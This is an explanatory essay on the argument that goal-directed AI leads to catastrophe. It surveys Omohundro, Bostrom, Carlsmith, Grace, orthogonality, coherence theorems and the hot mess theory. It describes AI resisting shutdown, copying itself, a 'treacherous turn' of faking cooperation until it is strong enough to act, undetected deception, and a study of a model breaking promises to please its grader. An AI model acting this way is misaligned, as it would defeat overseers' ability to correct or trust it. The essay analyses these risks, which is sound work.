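# The argument from goal-directed AI to catastrophe, and how far it can be extrapolated

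## What does the argument say, and what does a reader need to know first?

The argument from goal-directed AI to catastrophe starts from how systems behave when they search for ways to reach a goal, and from the premise that future AI will do this far better than people can. Its conclusion is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of its vocabulary. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend its strongest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Academic philosophers tend to state the argument more guardedly. For example, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it the Problem of Power-Seeking and say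 that advanced AI is likely to seek power dangerously "under certain assumptions".

Defenders argue roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI that can carry out long, difficult projects in the real world. To succeed, a system has to behave as though it wants certain results, by planning, noticing obstacles and getting round them. Nobody knows how to fix exactly which results a trained system will pursue, so a very capable one will pursue something its developers did not intend. For almost any such goal, the system will achieve more by staying switched on, keeping its goals unchanged and controlling more resources. People threaten this because they can shut the system down, retrain it or build a rival. If the AI is much more capable than humanity, humanity loses the conflict, even if the AI bears no malice. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement from early 2025, compares the AI's indifference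 to ours towards crabgrass on a building site. It puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

### A chess program and a company

A chess program such as Stockfish is an optimiser, meaning a system that searches among options for those that score highest on some measure. It examines its possible moves and the replies to them, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for a high score. A program that examines a hundred million lines of play applies more of it than one that examines a thousand.

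Stockfish is also goal-directed, at least on the board. It chooses moves because of where they lead, and it does so from almost any position. If its plan is blocked, it finds another way to win. When people in this debate say an AI "wants" something, they mean it in this modest sense. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they mean reliably steering towards certain outcomes, with or without feelings. Checkmate is Stockfish's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Winning the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, a means to checkmate, and Stockfish will give up its own queen when that wins the game.

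Now suppose that someone gives an AI agent an email account, a web browser and a bank balance, and tells it to run a company as profitably as it can. If the agent takes the instruction at face value, profit is its final goal, and customers, cash and working servers are means to that goal. The agent has a much wider range of options than Stockfish, which can choose only among legal chess moves, none of which affects the power switch. The company agent can sign contracts, write software and talk to people, including the people who could switch it off.

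*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, considers a smaller case in which an assistant with a browser and limited access to a user's money has to buy a great television at a great price. Lying to a seller or breaking into a website could be part of a good plan for doing that. According to the essay, this shows only that such plans are possible, and a company would probably notice and stop an assistant that was sending deceptive emails. The essay's concern is deception that nobody notices, which training would continue to reward.

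MIRI makes a stronger connection. It argues that solving problems over a long time horizon "is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior", because a long project keeps going wrong and only a system that keeps returning to its target will finish. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, discusses whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persistence, planning and experiments of its own. The answer begins with "Possibly", since a simple drug might turn out to be enough. So on their own account, the link between hard tasks and goal-directedness is a strong tendency, and it could be weaker for some valuable tasks than for others.

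Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than any person, or than all of humanity together, at almost every mental task. MIRI suggests picturing, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do. Each could do about 190 years of thinking in a week. MIRI grants that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments and construction would still take time.

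"Intelligence" also has a narrow meaning here. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. The definition doesn't include good judgement about which ends are worth having.

### How developers make a present-day model

The programmers of the chess engine Stockfish wrote down what counts as winning, but nobody writes the equivalent into a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and agents. Developers start with billions of numbers, called weights, and an algorithm adjusts them in stages.

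The first stage is pretraining on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The model receives a passage, predicts the next word or piece of a word, and gets a score for the prediction. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *How AI Actually Works*, a lesson from Binghamton University, describes billions of such steps across trillions of word-pieces. The resulting model is very good at continuing text but is not yet much of an assistant, and it may respond to a request for advice by writing more of the request.

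Developers then train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. After that they use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from human raters who compare answers, or from succeeding at a task, which *How we teach AI models* likens to feedback from a coach.

To train the company agent, a developer might reward it whenever a simulated firm ends the year with more money. The reward changes the agent's weights, but it does not insert an instruction to maximise profit or obey the law. The finished agent might pursue profit, or something that usually accompanied profit in the simulations, or it might have a bundle of habits that add up to no single goal. MIRI describes AIs as "grown, not designed", and quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says that researchers designed the learning algorithm but do not really understand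 how the resulting networks work. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise says that nobody can look at 500 billion weights and see what behaviour they encode.

Because of this opacity, developers cannot confirm that a model's goals are safe by reading them directly. Pessimists cannot read the goals either, so they have to argue from what training tends to produce.

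### How the argument developed

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. When he presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, his example was a robot that plays chess. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that unless its makers took great care, the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. A robot that is off plays no chess, so if a robot can represent its own off switch and chooses actions by how much good chess they lead to, it will rank letting people turn it off very low. Omohundro writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained this to friends. The reasoning doesn't apply to the chess program Stockfish, which cannot represent its own off switch.

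Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This definition allows for prevention, and he ended the talk by hoping for systems that combine intelligence with human values.

Bostrom kept Omohundro's idea, as he acknowledges, but dropped the word "drive". He points out that people file tax returns without having any drive to, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He recast Omohundro's list as the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means. His own list has self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had already told his audience in Memphis that he did not care what the system's goal was, but Bostrom stated the general claim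 explicitly, and researchers have since tried to turn it into theorems.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added an account of how disaster could arrive without warning. Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause fewer accidents as they get smarter. People conclude, from good data, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a closed environment, see it behave well, and let it out. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real goals once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. The company agent would likewise keep honest books for as long as the auditors could have it replaced. If Bostrom is right, a spotless test record could come from a safe system or from a dangerous one that is waiting until it is strong enough to act.

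The book also argued that the first superintelligence might be able to take control of everything else. Betz (2017) formally reconstructs the reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and describes this premise as the AI's power to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control.

Yudkowsky and Soares updated the argument for modern machine learning. Omohundro's version didn't depend on how the system was built, and his talk grouped neural networks with theorem provers. Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their argument on the training process. They argue that training a system to succeed is already training it to want, and that its wants will be only loosely related to what the trainers rewarded, much as evolution selected people for survival and reproduction and produced people who crave ice cream. They also reach a far stronger conclusion than Omohundro did, that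 if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They call this "the most direct extrapolation" from what people know today. They add that the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built such a machine yet, and they want all work that could lead to one to stop.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. It is the standard answer to a common first reaction to the argument, that a really intelligent machine would see how stupid or wicked it is to wreck the world for a company's profits. Skill at planning does not depend on what the plan is for. A chess program with the sign of its score reversed will search just as hard for ways to lose.

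In a supplement page titled *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the orthogonality thesis using the example of tiny titanium cubes. A person who badly needed money could work out how to make the cubes efficiently if a buyer paid enough. Another possible mind could do all the same calculations and act on them directly, with cubes as its final goal. That mind would not be making a mistake about cubes, and it might even be able to pass a written exam in ethics.

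Philosophers have objected that moral understanding may be part of intelligence, so that a superintelligence would also excel at ethics. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, grants that it might, but replies that knowing what one ought to do is different from caring about it. A subtler objection draws on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it seems that it would have to be motivated by them. Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that its judgement was not sincere, but the machine would be no less dangerous.

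These replies successfully defend a claim about what is possible. Dung himself points out that if moral learning and general learning usually develop together, a superintelligence could be very likely to turn out moral, and the thesis would still be strictly true.

The thesis's defenders say much the same. Bostrom notes that it concerns which combinations are logically possible, and does not imply that giving an AI any particular goal would be easy. The entry *Orthogonality Thesis* on the reference site Arbital states it as the claim that at least one such agent exists among all possible designs. That claim need not hold for every way of building an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the thesis does not imply anything about how hard it is to create an AI with one objective or another. For the company agent, then, the thesis establishes that a brilliant profit-maximiser with no concern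 for people could exist, but not how often pretraining on human text, followed by rewards for good results, would produce one.

In practice people confuse the two. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose the weaker reading, so the polls are weak evidence of how people understand the thesis. The post is more persuasive about the reasoning that the confusion encourages, which is that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a deadly goal because there are vastly many possible goals and only a tiny fraction are compatible with human survival. That would follow if building an AI were like drawing a goal at random, but developers choose the data, rewards and tests with a purpose. MIRI comes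 close to this inference when it writes that most of the "lottery tickets" humanity could draw are losing ones. MIRI also argues separately that current training cannot reliably aim at a chosen goal, and its conclusion has to rest on that argument.

### Could, probably, almost certainly

To show that AI development could lead to disaster, an argument needs only one coherent route from one to the other. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence supply most of that route, and Bostrom's 2012 paper argues for roughly this much. He concludes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share humane values, or that one with an innocuous goal would leave human interests alone.

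Showing that catastrophe is possible does not show that it is probable. Betz reads Bostrom's 2014 book as coming close to claiming that it is probable, with catastrophe as a "plausible *default* outcome" of a rapid rise to superintelligence. The Cold Takes essay makes the claim outright, on the assumption that developers train powerful AI by trial and error and take no specific countermeasures. AI Impacts, a research project that sets out the argument premise by premise, is more cautious and gives the conclusion a "non-negligible probability". It insists that the question is quantitative. The answer depends on how many AI systems have bad goals, how far those goals differ from ours, how much smarter the systems are than everyone else and how easily they could cause destruction.

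The claim "This will almost certainly happen" requires every way of avoiding catastrophe to fail. Developers must fail to give the AI acceptable goals, earlier and weaker AI must fail to help them enough, governments must fail to intervene in time, and the AI must win. MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent is a claim of this kind, although it already assumes that governments do not respond aggressively. Yudkowsky made a similar claim when, as Kraus reports, he told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI.

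Most of the dispute is about how likely catastrophe is. The Cold Takes essay puts the range of estimates at roughly 1 to 99 per cent, and people at both ends can accept that catastrophe is possible. Kraus calls near-certainty of catastrophe premature, because nobody yet knows how hard it is to give a superintelligence acceptable goals, whether a misaligned one would win, or how the world will change before it arrives. He thinks it is also far too early for sceptics to conclude that they are right, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

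## What are its premises, and where do its key words change meaning?

How likely catastrophe is depends on how likely each step towards it is, so it helps to have the steps written out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each one assumes the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
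2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together they will do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
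5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The argument requires advanced capability, not superintelligence. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. An agentic planner makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if its model lets it predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it stopped people from turning it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a planner in this sense, but its model covers only the game. The company agent's model includes emails, bank accounts and the people who could replace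 it, so the agent could have all three properties.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compresses the same reasoning into three steps before looking for holes in it.

| Step | Reasons people give for it | Nearest of the six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed | Such systems are valuable, training may produce them by accident, and "coherence arguments" may imply that partly goal-directed systems become more so | 1 and 2 |
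| The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe | Useful goals are easy to find if they can be deadly and hard to find if they can't, and nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal | 3 |
| If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad | AI destroys humanity quickly, or gradually gathers more power and resources than people have | 4 and 5 |

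The two versions differ in how many systems have to go wrong. Grace's outline makes claims about any given system and then about most systems, whereas Carlsmith's argument needs only some systems to seek power. A later version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, also claims only that "at least some" superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed. A claim about some systems is easier to defend, but the last steps of the argument then have to show that a few rogue systems would overcome people who have many other AI systems to help them.

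Few people in this debate dispute the first and last of Carlsmith's premises. Some doubt the premise about incentives, because tasks such as translation don't seem to require planning, but companies are openly trying to build AI that can do an employee's job. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that existing AI agents have many of the features that dangerous power-seeking would require. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mostly on the premises that alignment is hard, that misaligned systems will seek power, and that they will succeed.

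An argument also has to use its words in the same sense throughout. If "goal-directed" has a weaker meaning in the premise that future AI will be goal-directed than in the premise that goal-directed AI is dangerous, it doesn't follow that future AI will be dangerous. Philosophers call this equivocation, and critics have found it in three of this argument's main terms.

### Optimisation

People use "optimisation" for three different things. In training, an algorithm optimises a model by searching for weights that score well. A chess engine optimises when it searches through possible moves. An observer can also describe almost anything as optimising something, whether or not any search takes place.

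*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score highly on an objective it represents. Its example of something that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a tool that would. The cap itself searches for nothing. A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimiser. Training lowers an image classifier's error rate, for example, but the finished classifier does not generally search for ways to reduce its errors.

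The merely descriptive sense is close to empty. Any object gets a perfect score on a measure that is 1 if the object does what it in fact does and 0 if it does anything else. A brick is an excellent optimiser by this standard, so calling it one tells us nothing new about it.

In reinforcement learning, "optimising for reward" can describe what the training algorithm does or what the model is trying to do, and the two are easy to confuse. When the company agent earns a reward, the algorithm strengthens the computations behind its decisions. Those computations may be about unpaid invoices and unsold stock, and none of them has to be about reward, because selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with it. So even though training optimises a model for reward, it doesn't follow that the model is trying to get reward, or that a very capable model would seize control of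 whatever hands the reward out.

Training could still produce a model that pursues reward, and there is now some evidence that it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

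Early in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for the other copy. Late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though more strongly on some than on others. So training for reward can produce a model that adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, but this is a finding about one training run and doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else.

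Defenders can repair the argument by replacing the shift in meaning with a factual claim, that training on long, hard tasks tends to produce systems that search for ways to reach goals. MIRI has tried to support this claim by arguing that hard tasks and goal pursuit are linked. The repair adds a premise that might be false. Hubinger and colleagues write that researchers have a very poor understanding of when training produces an optimiser, and they assume, without claiming to have shown it, that a system that searches will have coherent objectives. This uncertainty should not reassure developers much, since training could also produce an optimiser they never intended to build.

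### Goal-directedness

Businesses want goal-directed AI because a user can give it an objective and leave it to work out the steps. Grace doubts that this kind of goal-directedness would make most goals deadly. She thinks the deadly kind is utility maximisation, which means always choosing the action that does most for one measure of how good outcomes are. For many such measures, the agent has a reason to control anything that could affect its score. It may then conflict even with agents whose goals look compatible with its own. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them.

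A system can reliably promote an outcome without being like this. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough of them it could keep a house tidy, but it would not look for strange new ways to make the house tidier. AI Impacts gives the horse as another example of a useful agent that isn't zealous about anything. At the far end of her spectrum, Grace puts a thermostat so resourceful that it builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

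No physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. But Grace thinks that humans, who are far from this ideal, are already close enough to it to be alarming.

Grace also uses the argument's own premise against it. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal causes disaster, then systems that fall somewhat short of maximising will cause smaller problems for their buyers, who will prefer less agentic ones. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Her point is reasonable where the harm falls on customers but weaker where it falls on others, and she concedes that the market would probably produce more agency than is good for society.

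In an essay for Human Progress, a critic of instrumental convergence makes a similar charge about the word "goal". The critic argues that a chess program's goal lasts for one game at most, whereas a person's goals persist from one situation to the next, and that no chess engine resists being switched off, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. But a chess engine can't represent its own off switch, so we can infer little from its behavior about a system with strategic awareness. The critic recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that further instructions always override. That would help if developers could choose a model's goals, but whether they can is disputed.

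Like Yudkowsky and Soares, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats reliable steering towards an outcome as enough for goal-directedness. This definition makes it easier to show that future AI will be goal-directed, but harder to show that goal-directed AI will be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes goal-directedness as a matter of degree. If it is, someone still has to specify how much of it is dangerous.

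Behaviour is also rarely consistent with only one goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse running towards some cheese. The mouse may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. For the company agent, "make as much profit as possible" and "make as much profit as possible within the law" are consistent with the same behaviour until breaking the law would increase profit. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. Even if they are right, a rough description of a system's goals can still predict much of what it does. But it is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones the argument is about.

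Carlsmith tries to avoid this trouble by not relying on utility maximisation. His main example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system counts as an agentic planner if it does something close enough to this for the comparison to predict its behaviour. It need not have simple or long-term objectives, or plan in every situation. AlphaGo qualifies, but thermostats, forest fires and bottle caps do not. Carlsmith still considers muddy abstractions in this area one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

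A planner in this modest sense may have no use for power. In the later essay, Carlsmith writes that he had previously left instrumental convergence too vague, and he spells out the conditions for power-seeking. The AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. It must also judge seeking power to be better overall than its best alternative, given the chance of failure and any reluctance about the means. He expects future agents to meet the conditions on planning and motivation by default, but he calls the case that their incentives will favour power-seeking "much less clear", even for superintelligence.

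This repair works, but it no longer follows automatically that an AI with a goal will seek power. According to Carlsmith, the traditional argument reaches that conclusion by imagining an AI that could take over the world very easily and by many routes, so that neither the risk of failure nor its scruples would hold it back much. This reasoning depends on a strong premise about how much more capable AI will be than everyone else.

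### Intelligence

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces the argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both, but think each is about a different kind of intelligence. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which is like ours but greater and includes the ability to step back and ask what is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

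Go programs have superhuman instrumental intelligence and threaten nobody, because they never consider anything beyond the board. A dangerous version would need thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think this could not also think "Killing all humans has negative utility". They find any line between the two thoughts arbitrary, and see no reason why a program that can look beyond the board for means couldn't also reconsider its ends.

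Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system that is good enough at reaching goals in the wider world will have to understand power supplies, banks and people, because they affect whether it succeeds, and it can think about ethics too. Häggström separates being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A smarter agent can consider whether the moon consists of green cheese, but it is less likely to conclude that it does. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, killing all humans need not have negative utility, and a smarter Go program will see this. If the phrase means more suffering in the world, the program can agree that killing all humans has negative utility and still go ahead, since preventing suffering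 isn't its goal.

Reflecting on the goal would not easily change it either, because the program would judge any other goal by the standard it has, which is winning at Go.

Häggström has the stronger case in the dispute about validity. The argument can allow an AI to reflect on its goals, as long as reflection doesn't reliably make it safe. But his repair fails if the objection that Dung answered is right, and any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover objective moral truths and act on them. He calls this possibility the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. Even if it is true, humans might not be safe, because the moral truths could favour human extinction. Häggström admits to some circularity, because he takes for granted that an AI can have a stable final goal. He ultimately claims that the probability of catastrophe is above zero, and stresses that he doesn't mean a tiny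 one.

Another difficulty is that today's models may not have one clear final goal, as Häggström's Go player does. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they lack clear insight into what their final goals are, if they have any. A trained model could be in the same position, since nobody wrote a final goal into it. If it has competing tendencies, reflection could well change what it does, for better or worse.

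The meaning of "intelligence" can also shift between the ability of one mind and the power of a whole society. Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other species because they are smarter, and that something smarter than humans would dominate them. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person today, who can get drinks from overseas. Most of the difference comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

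The simplest way to fix the ambiguity of "intelligence" is to name the abilities that matter. Carlsmith does this by specifying systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and he says his argument depends very little on the word. Proponents must still show that AI systems would get the knowledge, money and allies that make clever people powerful. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. But they might lack the legal rights people have, and the money they earn might go to their owners.

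## Do more capable systems pursue goals more consistently?

The argument for catastrophe would be stronger if capability by itself made a system's goals more consistent. Even if today's models are bundles of habits with no single goal, they would become more like Stockfish as they improved, whether or not anyone wanted them to. Some defenders of the argument have thought that mathematical theorems come close to proving that capability has this effect. Other researchers have since checked what the theorems cover, and a few have tried to measure whether more capable systems are more consistent.

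### The money pump

Suppose the company agent can rent one of three warehouses. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will always pay one unit of money to swap its warehouse for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units. A landlord offers C, and the agent pays a unit to switch. The landlord then offers B in place of C, and after that A in place of B, and the agent pays both times. It is back in warehouse A with 97 units. After 33 rounds, it has warehouse A and one unit.

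Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) sets it up so that the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The loss is therefore due to the agent's preferences, not to bad luck or ignorance. No set of scores could represent those preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

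An agent maximises expected utility if some assignment of numbers to outcomes makes it always choose the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. A coin toss between an outcome worth 10 and one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this pattern if, and only if, they meet four conditions:

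- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third thing.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

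The warehouse agent breaks the second condition. People who use money pumps to predict AI behaviour generalise from such cases. Harris's *Summary* of work by the philosopher Adam Bales splits their reasoning into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do.

The first claim is plausible for very capable systems. If people could find and exploit a superintelligence's inconsistencies, the superintelligence could presumably find them too. But an inconsistency that nobody exploits does the agent no harm, so the agent may reasonably leave it alone. The other two claims have more serious problems.

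### Avoiding exploitation without maximising anything

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) reviews the theorems usually cited for the second claim and finds that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. "Dutch book" theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

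Completeness is easy to overlook, because an agent that has to choose will always choose something. Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. Many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap cannot be an expected utility maximiser.

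There is a money pump for agents like this too. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between that and the album, so it may swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg. It now has the egg without the dollar, which is definitely worse than what it started with.

However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After it gives up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg without the dollar and keeps the album.

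Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would move on to a second choice only if some option there was no worse than what it was giving up, so the rule always permits at least one option. The agent also never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one. Every forbidden option is worse than something the agent turned down. If the agent preferred a forbidden option to a permitted one, then by transitivity the permitted option would also be worse than what the agent turned down, and the rule would forbid it too.

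In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) also concludes that the exploitation argument fails, but he thinks the way it fails can help in working out how to model advanced AI.

Defenders can reply that gaps lead to worse outcomes when the future is uncertain. Imagine that the company agent cares about profit and goodwill, with no exchange rate between them. One deal would raise profit by 10 and lower goodwill by 1, and a later deal would do the reverse. If the agent considers each deal separately, it may decline both, even though accepting both would raise profit and goodwill by 9 each. An agent that knows both offers are coming can avoid this mistake, but one that doesn't would do better with a fixed exchange rate, and adopting that rate closes the gap.

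Thornley replies that in such cases the agent loses because of its ignorance, which need not mean its preferences are defective. That seems right about rationality, but it is less reassuring as a prediction about AI, because training that rewards results will select against agents that lose on both counts, whatever the reason. This is only a tendency, well short of a theorem, and its strength depends on the training.

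### What an expected utility maximiser would do

Even if advanced AI did maximise expected utility, we might learn very little from that fact. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function gives a system a point at each moment for doing whatever it would in fact do, given everything that has happened so far. A robot that only twitches would get a perfect score on its version of this function, yet it has no use for money or power.

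The behaviour of the agent with the three warehouses is likewise perfectly consistent if it values the experience of moving from A to C to B and back again enough to pay one unit per move. We can call it a victim only if we assume that it cares about which warehouse it ends up with and how much money it has left.

One defence, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024), makes that assumption explicit. It considers a simplified world in which each action has exactly one result and the agent's values concern only the state of the world at some final time. If an agent in this world steers towards final state X when Y is equally available, and on another occasion towards Y when X is equally available, it can't strictly prefer each to the other. Its choices make sense only if it doesn't care which it gets.

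So the mathematics has real content once we assume that an agent cares about outcomes, but it can't justify that assumption. Shah objected to inferring goal-directedness from intelligence alone, and treated how likely people are to choose to build goal-directed AI as a separate question.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies to Shah that an argument that rules out no behaviour can still change how likely different behaviours are. If a system already cares somewhat about outcomes, removing its inconsistencies will get it more of what it cares about, so we should expect some drift towards consistency. I find this reply convincing but limited.

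 It leaves open how strong the drift is and whether other effects of growing capability outweigh it, and those are matters for measurement.

### Ranking sea anemones and companies

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) proposed that things become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and made the first attempt to measure this, using a small survey. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, had noticed that clever people often undermine their own plans, and that language models that go wrong seldom seem to be pursuing some other clear goal.

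He recruited 14 acquaintances, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. Some of them listed AI models, living things, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five raters then sorted all 60 by intelligence. Six others sorted them by coherence, which the instructions explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain the thing's behaviour, and partly as how far it was from being a "hot mess". The raters did not know the hypothesis.

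Within each category, one group tended to rank as less coherent the entries that the other group ranked as more intelligent. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

The survey in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* is weak evidence about AI, because it measures what people think of when they hear the word "coherent". A simple thing is easy to describe, so it can look single-minded. Sohl-Dickstein, who ran the survey, suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and that we may just understand fewer of their actions. One reply noted a further problem with the organisations in the survey. If an organisation can become well known through either intelligence or coherence, the two will tend to look opposed in a list of well-known organisations, even if they are unrelated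 among organisations in general.

A more damaging reply retold the argument from the point of view of an amoeba. Humans are far less consistent than amoebas, so an amoeba could conclude that humans pose little threat, even though they can kill it with bleach. Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated the general point, suggesting that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50. If its successor has a capability of 1,000 and applies only a fifth coherently, its effective capability is 200, which makes it four times as effective despite being less coherent.

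### Splitting errors into bias and variance

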